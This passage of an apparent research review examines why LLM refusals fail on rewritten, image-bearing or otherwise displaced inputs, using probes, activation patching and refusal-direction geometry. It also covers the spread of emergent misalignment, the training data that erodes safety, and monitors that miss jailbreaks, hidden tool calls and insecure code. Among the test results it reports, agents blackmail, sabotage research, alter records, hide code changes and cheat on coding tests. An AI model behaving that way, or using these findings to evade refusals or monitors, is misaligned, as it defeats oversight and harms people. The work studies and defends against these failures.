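| Llama3-8B (fine-tuned) | 3.7% | 67.7% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-7B (fine-tuned) | 18.7% | 69.7% | 17.3% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (in context) | 2.3% | 43.0% | 1% | 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (in context) | 0% | 12.0% | 0% | 28% |

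Removing the harmful examples shrinks the gap between plain and rewritten requests from 64 points to 39 in Llama3-8B, which is still large. In Gemini the gap falls from 41 points to 10, so most of the effect there came from the harmful examples. Claude gave more harmful answers without them, perhaps because the examples had triggered refusals. Each test used only 100 harmful prompts, and companies may filter their models' inputs and outputs. GPT-5.3 Instant gave a harmful answer to only 1% of rewritten requests, and most of its refusals were in plain English.

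Poor comprehension cannot explain the results in Llama3-8B. The researchers turned each harmful prompt into a harmless one of the same form, for example by replacing trafficking endangered species with protecting them. The version of the model that had seen harmful examples carried out 91.7% of these requests in plain English and 87.3% in rewritten form.

General damage from fine-tuning is also an unlikely explanation, because the model adapted on harmless examples still answered almost no harmful requests in plain English. Adding examples of refusals in plain English only reduced its harmful answers to rewritten requests from 40.3% to 38.3%, while adding the same refusals in rewritten form reduced them to 8.3%. The coverage explanation predicts this difference, although the new examples could instead have lowered the score needed for a refusal.

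In another variant, the models learned to write out every request in plain English before answering it. Harmful answers fell to 14.3% in Llama3-8B and from 49.3% to 20.7% in Gemma-7B. Both models evidently still had most of their ability to refuse, and the plain English version of the request was enough to trigger it.

Two results complicate this account. When the researchers sorted Llama3-8B's replies to rewritten harmful requests after harmless-only training, 41% complied, 10% refused and 49% were unclear. The rate of harmful answers therefore understates how much of its tendency to refuse the model had lost, though it often failed to produce anything usable. On a test in which the harmful request develops over three turns, the same kind of model gave harmful answers 12.7% of the time in plain English and 15.3% in rewritten form, a gap of only 2.6 percentage points.

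### Probing and patching the rewritten requests

The researchers trained probes on Llama3-8B's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless plain prompts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. In layers 16 to 20, the AUC was about 0.99 on plain prompts and 0.80 on rewritten ones. In the first eight layers, it was about 0.5 on rewritten prompts, no better than guessing.

If the scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, a drop in AUC from 0.99 to 0.80 means that the gap between the mean scores of harmful and harmless prompts has shrunk from 3.3σ to 1.2σ. Even the best threshold would now misclassify about 28% of each group, so resetting the threshold would only partly fix the problem. A probe trained on the rewritten prompts would show whether the rest of the separation had disappeared or moved to another direction.

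The model decodes the rewritten text mostly in its early layers. Switching off the fine-tuning changes in the first eight of its 32 layers cut its decoding success from 85.3% to 2.3%, while switching off those in the last eight left it at 74.3%. Since the probes work best at layers well after the early ones, slow decoding is probably not the main reason for the weak signal.

For the patching test, the researchers ran each harmful request in plain English and saved activations from selected early MLP layers and middle attention layers. They inserted these activations while the model was answering the rewritten version. Harmful answers fell from 52% to 2% in the model adapted on harmless examples and from 68% to 8% in the model adapted on harmful examples as well. Since the model's weights and the rewritten request stayed the same, the difference in activations must have contributed to the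 harmful answers.

However, *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* reports no control patches. The test counted harmful answers, not refusals, so a patch that made the model write nonsense would also have counted as a success. The researchers had harmless plain prompts matched to the harmful ones, and patching from those would have shown whether the effect depended on the request being harmful or only on its familiar form. The paper also doesn't report whether patched models still answered harmless rewritten requests. It doesn't explain why the rate of harmful answers before patching was 52%, when the main results give 40.3% for the same kind of training.

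The patch also supplied activations computed from the plain request, which is similar to giving the model the request in plain English. The result therefore supports displacement as a cause, but fits both the coverage and weak-signal explanations.

### Images that fall short of a working boundary

Models that accept images can be tested without first teaching them an artificial format. *MMAligner*, from August 2026, used 972 requests that each exist in two versions, one as text alone and one as text with an image. Four open models refused far fewer of the harmful requests in the version with an image. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate also fell, from 83% to 57%.

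The open models usually seem to have identified the harmful intent of a request even when an image was added. Two AI models compared the requests with and without the image. One rated the intent as the same in 97% of the harmful pairs, and the other in 98%. When the open models failed to refuse a harmful request with an image, between 83% and 98% of their replies addressed the harmful intent at least partly. People did not check these ratings.

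The researchers then computed a refusal direction from text alone. To find the boundary beyond which a model refuses, they pushed the activation of each of 20 harmless inputs along this direction until the model refused, then took the median push. They used the same direction for text and images but measured the boundary separately for each, because the push needed was different.

To check that direction mattered and not just distance, they moved 50 harmless image inputs the same distance in each of three directions. The table gives the share that each model then refused.

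| Direction of the push | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Away from refusal | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Perpendicular | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

A displacement of median size should make a model refuse about half of such inputs by construction, so the top row is weaker evidence than it appears. The other two rows are more informative because equally large displacements had little effect. However, an arbitrary direction may have no effect in any experiment, so a stricter control would use a perpendicular direction that the model is known to rely on, such as one that separates two topics.

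The next table compares how often the models refused harmful requests with how many of those requests lay beyond the boundary.

| Model | Refused as text | Beyond the boundary as text | Refused with an image | Beyond the boundary with an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.6% | 31.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 31.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 91.6% | 49.8% | 42.6% |
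| Llama-V | 76.2% | 89.0% | 49.3% | 51.9% |

The two measures agree well across models and types of input. *MMAligner* concludes that the safety mechanism learned from text still works, and that harmful requests with images escape it because they fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Fine-tuning the models to move these requests across the boundary raised the average refusal rate to 99% and reduced general ability by less than 2%.

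This is strong evidence that crossing the boundary leads to refusal, but it still comes from steering. The pushes moved harmless inputs, and the fine-tuning changed the weights. Neither restored the score that a particular harmful request had as text. An image might lower a request's score, raise the score needed for refusal, or do both, and any of these could leave the request on the wrong side of the boundary. Patching the text score into the matching image input would separate these possibilities.

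### Total distance and movement along a direction

If displacement does cause failures, its overall size may matter, or only its direction. Two papers from May 2026 appear to disagree about this. Both concern the drift in a model's weights that further training causes.

*Safety Anchor* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty at every layer for moving its activations away from those of the original model. As a comparison, it fine-tuned the model on 500 harmless examples without the penalty. The harmful training moved the activations less than the harmless training did, but still restored harmful behaviour. Most of the harm appeared while the average distance from the original activations stayed at about 35.

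A similar experiment limited how far the weights could move. Between two points in training, the distance from the original weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training moved the weights a distance of more than 2.

The penalty pushed training toward harmful solutions close to the original model. These experiments therefore show that harmful behaviour does not require a large total displacement, but ordinary harmful training, without the penalty, may still produce one.

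Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured movement in a few directions associated with refusal, which together form a refusal subspace. They followed Llama-3.1-8B through 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, with and without a penalty on movement inside that subspace:

loss = task loss + λ × average of |P(h′ − h)|²

Here h is an activation before the learned change and h′ is the activation after it. P keeps only the part of the change that lies in the refusal subspace, so the activation can change freely in every other direction.

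| Measure on harmful prompts | Before training | After training without the penalty | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the activation and its part in the refusal subspace | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Length of that part, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Rotation of the subspace (0 means none) | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Attacks that succeed | 7% | 41% | 12% |

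Without the penalty, the refusal measures and the success of attacks changed together at every checkpoint, which alone shows only a correlation. The penalty provides stronger evidence because the researchers used it to control the movement directly. As they raised λ from 0 to 0.5, the success rate of attacks after training fell steadily from 41% to 7%, while an overall ability score fell only from 0.781 to 0.749.

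The figures also imply a large total displacement. Suppose they describe a typical activation whose original length is 1. Its part inside the refusal subspace shrinks from 0.91 to 0.62, and its part outside grows from about 0.41 to 0.76. The activation must then have moved by at least

√(0.29² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.45

or 45% of its original length. Because total distance and movement within the subspace were both large, the run without the penalty can't show which one mattered. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to an unrelated set of directions. If attacks succeeded just as rarely afterwards, the benefit would come from restricting training in general.

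The refusal subspace may be too broad as well. A cosine of 0.91 means that 83% of an activation's squared length lies inside it, which is surprisingly high for a few directions meant to capture refusal. Those directions may also include a component that most inputs share.

The two papers are compatible because they measure different quantities. Any displacement δ has a part along the refusal direction and a part perpendicular to it:

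|δ|² = (part along)² + (perpendicular part)²

The total can stay fixed while the balance between the two parts changes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a long displacement can also easily have only a small component along any given direction. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so a displacement of length 35 in a random direction typically has a component of only 35/√4096, or about 0.55, along the refusal direction. A displacement of length 5 entirely along the refusal direction would change the score about nine times as much.

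This geometry also applies to drift between kinds of input. Here the same weights process both kinds, so a displacement affects behaviour only if the later layers respond to it. A Hausa prompt could therefore lie far from its English version and still get a refusal, while a smaller shift in another language could prevent one.

Other findings from training don't apply to differences between inputs. *Safety Anchor* reports that holding the activations of a few harmful prompts close to their original values worked only at the last layer, where it cut harmful replies to 5.8%. At earlier layers, more than half of replies were still harmful, because training could change the layers that followed. In a fixed model, those layers are the same for every input, so if a patch made every token's activation at one layer identical for two inputs, the outputs would be identical too, however early the layer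 was.

Training searches for changes that reduce its loss, so a penalty on distance favors harmful changes that stay close to the original model. An ordinary translation or long document involves no such search, so a large distance could still be a useful warning sign for these inputs, even if it does not cause the failure.

Total distance can also be a misleading measure of danger. In one variant of the rewriting experiment, the researchers randomly deleted characters from the rewritten text. Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 64.3% of harmful requests when 5% of characters were deleted, but to only 0.7% when 40% were deleted, because it could no longer read the requests. The heavier deletion presumably moved the activations further from those of plain text, although the researchers did not measure this. The most dangerous inputs may be those that differ enough from plain text to avoid refusal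 but that the model can still understand.

Movement along particular directions therefore explains failure better than total distance does, but the harmfulness direction is probably not the only one that matters. Movement along the refusal direction seems to account for much of the failure with images, whereas restoring an agent's harmfulness score to its chat level often left its behaviour unchanged. Displacement in other directions may raise the score a model needs to refuse. Researchers could test this by splitting the difference between matched inputs into two patches, one that restores only the harmfulness score and one that restores everything else. If the second patch brought back refusals while the score stayed low, the weak-signal explanation would be incomplete, and the rest of the activation would matter, as the coverage explanation predicts.

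## Whether alignment training carries over to inputs that lie close by

Developers can't write alignment examples for every language, document length and set of tools, so they rely on good behaviour carrying over from the examples they have. If displacement in activation space can cause failures, a model might show more of the trained behaviour on new inputs that lie closer to the training inputs. If this proximity claim is true, developers could measure distances before training to find out which kinds of input their examples will miss.

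Testing the claim requires a measure of carry-over. One option compares the rise in refusals of harmful requests on the new kind of input with the rise on the kind used in training:

carry-over = (new after − new before) / (trained after − trained before)

Suppose training in English raises refusals from 10% to 90% in English and from 10% to 50% in Hausa. The gain in Hausa is half the gain in English, so carry-over is 50%. If the proximity claim is right, carry-over should be higher for a language whose prompts lie nearer the English ones than Hausa prompts do, provided the model understands that language and Hausa equally well. The distances must be measured before training, because training could itself move the inputs it affects closer together.

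### Close in wording, in topic or in activations

Two inputs with similar wording or the same topic could be close or distant in a model's activations, and the distance may change from layer to layer. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" have nearly the same wording but different topics, while a request for help with a burglary and its Hausa translation have the same topic but no words in common.

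Most studies of carry-over vary the wording, topic or task, because researchers can control these when they write the data. Inputs described as very different in these studies look different to a reader, but the model may represent them as close together. Unless someone measures activations first, a supporter of the proximity claim can explain any result by saying that the inputs must have been close if training carried over and far apart if it didn't.

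The simplified calculation used earlier for the coverage explanation shows why closeness might matter. In that calculation, one training step changes a layer's output for a new activation h by −η Σ gᵢ (hᵢ · h). If all activations have length L, and D is the distance between h and the training activation hᵢ, then

hᵢ · h = L² − D²/2

so a nearer input receives a larger change. But a larger change is an improvement only if the new input needs the same correction. Let g be for the new input what gᵢ is for training example i, the direction in which changing the output increases the error fastest. The step changes that error by approximately

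−η Σ (gᵢ · g)(hᵢ · h)

The error falls when gᵢ and g point the same way and rises when they point in opposite directions, with the largest rise for the nearest inputs. For example, training a model to refuse to explain how to commit a fraud might make it refuse to explain how to detect one, because the two requests lie close together.

### A bound from learning theory

Researchers studied this kind of problem long before chatbots, with examples such as a spam filter trained on some people's email and then used on someone else's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new inputs. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of estimating from samples, it is:

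error(new) ≤ error(old) + ½d + λ

Here error(old) is the share of old inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The divergence, d, measures how much the old and new inputs differ, based on how often the rules that the learner could have chosen disagree with each other. Any two of those rules may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and ½d is the largest such gap over all pairs of rules. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on old and new inputs that any single rule achieves. A large λ means that no available rule handles both sets well.

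The proof compares the trained rule with the best joint rule, whose error rates on old and new inputs add up to λ. On new inputs, the trained rule can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on new inputs than on old ones, and on old inputs they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. If the trained rule is wrong on 2% of old inputs, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, the trained rule is wrong on at most 15% of new inputs.

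The bound only gives a maximum error rate, so a model can still do well on distant inputs. In the two-dimensional example, the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 2. If the second coordinate of every new input is 3 higher, this rule still gets almost everything right. But suppose the learner could have drawn any straight boundary. It could then have chosen a rule that refuses whenever the second coordinate exceeds 1.5, or one that never refuses. These two rules disagree on nearly all the new inputs and almost none of the old ones, so ½d is about 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. If the learner could only have set thresholds on the first coordinate, ½d would be about zero. Divergence therefore depends on which directions the rules can use, which fits the evidence that movement along particular directions explains failures better than total distance does.

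Nearby inputs are not necessarily safe either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which old and new points alternate along a line. The correct label is 0 for every old point and 1 for every new one. Each available rule labels everything below some threshold 1 and the rest 0. With 1,000 points of each kind, any interval contains almost equal shares of both, so ½d, the bound's measure of the distance between them, is only 0.1%. But a rule that labels everything 0 is right about every old point and wrong about every new one. The bound still holds because λ, the lowest combined error any one rule can achieve on the two kinds, is 99.9%.

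The same paper proves that neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough by itself to guarantee success for any learning method that has no labelled examples of the new kind, even if every input has the same correct label in both sets. Developers can estimate divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and measuring how often it fails, but they need correct labels for the new inputs to estimate λ.

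The bound has little practical use for language models. A classifier can probably tell English activations from Hausa ones almost perfectly, in which case ½d is close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The theory also assumes that the representation of each input is fixed, but fine-tuning changes it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far alignment training carries over.

### From giving advice to taking action

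*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares training data that resembled a test with training data that did not. The test put Claude in fictional scenarios as an agent that had a goal and could pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

The test-like data consisted of new scenarios of the same kind, in which the AI did not take the harmful option. In the other dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice in a chat.

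| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary replies | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, replies with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers also ran an automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. These two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models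 is better evidence. Anthropic has since tested agents in other simulated workplaces and found that some altered records or hid a code change, so a good score on the original scenarios does not rule out other failures.

The test-like data helped much less on the test per token than the advice data did, which would not be expected if closeness in wording and format determined carry-over. Closeness in activations could still explain this result, since both the advice and the test involve breaking rules to achieve a reasonable goal, and the model may represent them similarly. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure activations.

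One of their comparisons is informative even without that measurement. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%. Both versions used the same prompts, so the prompts' distance from the test can't explain the difference. It must come from the replies, which affect gᵢ, the direction of the correction. The replies also have their own activations, and the rewritten ones might have been closer to what the model writes during the test.

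Another experiment favours the proximity claim. Almost all of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers left the user's messages unchanged but added tool definitions that the request didn't need, along with longer and more varied developer instructions. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agentic test during reinforcement learning. The claim predicts this result, because unused tools make a chat look more like an agent's transcript. But the same benefit could have come from the new instructions, some of which described situations where helping might be acceptable.

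A character's name can also matter more than the wording around it. In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI character was not named Claude. Changing a name hardly alters the text, but it may move the model away from its assistant state, as the role explanation predicts.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the data contained no conversations. This was a better result than OpenAI got from midtraining on documents about AI behaviour. Training on chats can also carry over only partially. For example, the chat-trained characters became weaker when models used tools to send emails.

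### From health questions to honest coding

OpenAI tested carry-over between topics more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They also trained a baseline model on the standard data alone, using the same amount of computation. The model trained with the synthetic conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 outside tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It showed a statistically significant improvement on 30 tests and a statistically significant decline on three.

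In a stricter version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. One of these tests used impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The model's score, where higher means less cheating, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained on trait conversations from every subject except health and science also improved on health tests.

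Another control kept the conversations from all subjects but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. As in the Anthropic experiment, changing what the model learned from the same prompts made a large difference, which a theory of carry-over based only on where prompts lie could not explain.

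Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts drawn from real use, and the average gain on these was only 3.6 points. The other 37 must therefore have improved by an average of

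(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37 ≈ 11.5 points

The training conversations were synthetic, so they may have been closer to the synthetic tests, which would fit the proximity claim. The model may also have recognised some of the tests, or the baseline may have had less room to improve on ordinary requests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that seemingly unrelated tests may depend on a few common tendencies, such as honesty. A health conversation and a coding task could then be close in the tendencies they depend on, despite their different topics. Their evidence for common tendencies is modest. Across OpenAI's models, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment tests was 0.107, and the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation in scores. They also didn't measure distances between activations.

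### Misbehaviour that spreads through shared features

Bad behaviour can also carry over from narrow training to unrelated requests, an effect researchers call "emergent misalignment". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in a single subject, such as car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one of the fine-tuned models suggested robbing a bank.

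To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features, each with its own direction. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active they had become, and steered the original model with the top 1,000. They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" because it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

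Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned such characters in pre-training. Fine-tuning on incorrect car advice strengthens one of them because that makes the advice more likely, and the model then gives bad answers on other subjects too.

The simplified calculation shows how a shared feature can spread a lesson. Suppose each activation is h = c + u, where c is common to all requests that the model answers in character and u is specific to the request. If the specific parts are perpendicular to c and to each other, the dot product of two different activations is |c|², while that of an activation with itself is |c|² + |u|². An unrelated request therefore receives this share of the change:

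|c|² / (|c|² + |u|²)

If the common part c has length 3 and the specific part u has length 1, the share is 90%; if the lengths are swapped, it is 10%. A lesson can spread to every topic when the common part is large, but it will stay local when the specific part is large.

The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the models still passed the misalignment tests. They began to fail when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. But the researchers measured the feature after training on each mixture, so they detected a change that had already happened rather than predicting it from the data.

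About 120 examples of secure code were enough to lower the misalignment score to 0.1% in a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. After longer training, however, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Both kinds of data removed the general misbehaviour, but secure code was more effective at correcting the insecure coding itself. This gives some support for a proximity effect, though only for proximity in topic and task.

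Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied topic and task separately. They wrote prompts on medicine, finance and sports that asked for advice, tutoring, a critique or a summary, making 12 combinations. They fine-tuned models on bad answers to one combination and tested them on all 12. Misbehaviour usually spread most to prompts with the same task, and changing the topic made less difference. Training on bad medical advice, for instance, would tend to affect financial advice more than medical summaries.

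Part of this pattern may be due to how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer, rather than to closeness. For example, a request for advice leaves more room than a request for a summary. When an AI judge rated how much room each prompt left, the fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts with higher ratings.

To avoid these problems, the researchers built an artificial language and trained a small model on it from scratch. A topic was a set of patterns and the order in which they tended to occur. A task was a rule for choosing the answer, such as giving the last pattern in the sequence. Each task had one answer labelled aligned and another labelled misaligned. Training the model on misaligned answers for one task in one topic raised its rate of misaligned answers on that task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five topics, including one almost entirely unrelated to the training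 topic. On other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points.

Misaligned answers also spread further between topics when the model had learned the task well. Askin and colleagues suggest that the model may perform a well-learned task with the same computations in every topic. If so, the model's representations of two inputs could become close even though the data had not changed. The evidence covers only six tasks, and the researchers did not compare the computations across topics.

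They also ran distillation experiments, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each next token. A misaligned teacher had an average misbehaviour rate of 83.3%, and the student started at 6.7%. Training the student on ordinary answers to a broad set of prompts raised its rate to 71.5%, while training it on over six times as many mathematics problems raised it to only 31.8%. The tests asked for medical and sports advice and critiques, so the mathematics problems were further from the tests in topic and task. But a misaligned teacher may also solve equations much as an aligned one does, which would give the student less to learn from each example.

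Distance hardly mattered when the researchers tried to undo the damage. Training on good answers to almost any one of the 12 combinations brought misbehaviour close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. Askin and colleagues think the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain why repair is so much easier. If so, these results show how readily a model returns to behaviour it has already learned, and they may be a poor guide to how far newly learned behaviour spreads.

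### Choosing training data by its activations

In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured activations before training to identify examples in ordinary datasets that look harmless but weaken a model's safety when developers fine-tune on them.

Their method, LARF, begins by choosing a layer. The researchers scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how many harmless prompts the model wrongly refused. In Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, layer 13 had the largest effect. They then averaged that layer's activations over harmful requests that received a refusal, and again over the same requests with a harmful answer. Each candidate training example got a score based on its activation h at the end of the reply:

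score = cos(h, mean of harmful answers) − cos(h, mean of refusals)

To test the scores, they fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, that then succeeded. The last column gives results for examples chosen by an earlier method, which compares how each example would change the model's weights.

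| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 chosen by LARF | 1,000 chosen by weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 24.5% |

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples instead reduced the rate to zero. Activations recorded in advance therefore predicted how much damage a set of examples would do.

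Removing the high-scoring examples from other datasets helped less. On another safety test, Llama-3.1's rate after training on code was 10.25% when the researchers removed examples flagged by LARF and 14.5% when they removed random ones. After training on mathematics, it was 14.5% either way.

The results fit the proximity claim only in part. LARF compares training examples with harmful requests like those in the safety tests, and the examples closest to harmful answers did the most damage. But the activation comes from the end of the reply, so it reflects the behavior the example trains as well as the position of its prompt. The score also predicts an average over a whole test, so it can't predict that what a model learns will carry over to requests in Hausa but not to requests in an agent's transcript.

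### An experiment that measures distance first

None of these five studies measured how far new kinds of input lie from the training inputs and used that distance to predict where the trained behaviour would appear.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Internal measurement | Prediction made before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Format, situation and quality of replies | None | None |
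| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Topic and reward | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Topic and share of bad data | Change in features after training | None |
| Askin and colleagues | Topic, task and teacher | A steering direction computed after training | None |
| Li and colleagues | Which examples to train on | Closeness to harmful answers and to refusals | Overall loss of safety |

The persona experiments by Zhao and colleagues did relate the spread of behaviour to distance inside the model, but role and distance changed together.

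A direct test would start with a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training, because earlier safety training could make almost any new examples look effective. Researchers would write matched harmful and harmless requests and put each into, say, 12 forms that preserve its meaning. These could include translations checked for accuracy, long documents with the request at the end, transcripts with irrelevant tools, and text rewritten by a reversible rule that the model has learned from harmless examples.

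Before any safety training, researchers would record the distance between each pair of forms of input at every layer, how many words the forms share, and how well the model completes the harmless requests in each. They would then use these figures to publish a prediction for every pair.

They would then train 12 copies of the model, each on a different form, using the same requests and equivalent replies, and test every copy on new requests in all 12 forms. This gives 132 combinations of a training form with a different test form. A form such as Swahili would be near the training data of some copies and far from that of others, so its general difficulty could not explain why some copies did better on it than others. They should measure carry-over by selectivity, which subtracts refusals of harmless requests. Otherwise a copy that refused everything would appear to show perfect carry-over.

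The design would also show whether training carries over equally well from English to Swahili and from Swahili to English. Distance alone could not explain a large difference, because the distance between the two languages is the same both ways. Researchers could compare total distance with distance along the harmfulness direction, and with the product (gᵢ · g)(hᵢ · h), which also accounts for what each example teaches.

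A correlation would leave the cause uncertain, so the last step would be to change the distance deliberately. For a given test form, the researchers would build two training sets with the same topics, number of examples and quality of replies, one nearer to that form in activation space and one further away. If the nearer set reliably produced more carry-over, developers could use activations to decide which examples to add. If distance made no difference, they would have to test each kind of input separately, even those close to the training data in activation space.

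## Detecting displaced inputs in deployed systems

A developer who can't train a model on every kind of input can still monitor the inputs that arrive, looking for ones that lie far from the data the developer has tested or for signs that the model is about to misbehave. A monitor that measures only distance would miss a plain English request for help with a fraud, because it lies close to the tested data, but might flag a harmless request for a recipe in Hausa. A monitor that looks only for signs of misbehavior may catch the fraud request, but it may not work on inputs in Hausa.

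### Measuring distance from familiar inputs

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an activation's distance from the average of a reference set with how much the reference activations normally vary. The developer picks a layer and a token position, runs the model on the reference inputs, and computes the mean of their activations, μ, and their covariance, Σ, a table of how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. For a new activation h, the distance is:

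D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

If the entries of a representation vary independently, the developer can calculate its distance from familiar inputs by dividing each entry's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. A deviation of 3 counts as 1.5 in an entry with a standard deviation of 2, but as 15 in one with a standard deviation of 0.2. The developer then sets a threshold that only a small share of familiar inputs, such as 1%, exceed.

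*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a version for reference data with safety labels. It computes separate means for safe and unsafe inputs, with a shared covariance, and measures each input's distance to the nearer mean. In the two-dimensional worked example, familiar inputs centre on (4, 0) and (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 1% of them lie more than 3 standard deviations from the nearer centre. In the offset case, the distance is 16.8 for harmful inputs at (1.5, 3) and 19.5 for harmless ones at (−2.5, 3). The detector flags both groups and ranks the harmless one as more unusual. It also flags a harmful input at (4, 3), with a distance of 15, although the model still refuses it.

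A new topic raises the distance for the same reason, even when it is harmless. If the reference set contains nothing about beekeeping, its activations may hardly vary along the directions that represent it, so the formula magnifies any movement in those directions.

The covariance is also hard to estimate. For the 4,096 entries of a Llama-3.1-8B activation, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values, and its estimate has no inverse if there are fewer than 4,097 reference examples. One solution is to add a small constant to each variance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) instead measures distance only along the directions in which the reference data varies most. This makes the estimate more stable, but it ignores the directions in which familiar inputs hardly vary, where an unfamiliar input may stand out.

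### Tests on kinds of failure missing from training

Commercial guard models have trained on so much safety data that it is difficult to find a failure they have never seen. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, hidden tool calls and insecure code, and used them as tests. They then combined each guard's score with a measure of unfamiliarity:

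combined score = guard score + λ × unfamiliarity

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They also tried replacing Mahalanobis distance with perplexity, which measures how badly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text, averaged over its tokens. The table shows results for guards based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

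| Monitor | Familiar unsafe conversations caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden tool calls caught | Insecure code caught | Average for the seven unfamiliar failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 46.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 64.7% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
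| With both | 91.1% | 70.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The published averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both measures, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. Using both measures adds 7 or 8 percentage points with or without those conversations, but almost all the insecure code still gets through.

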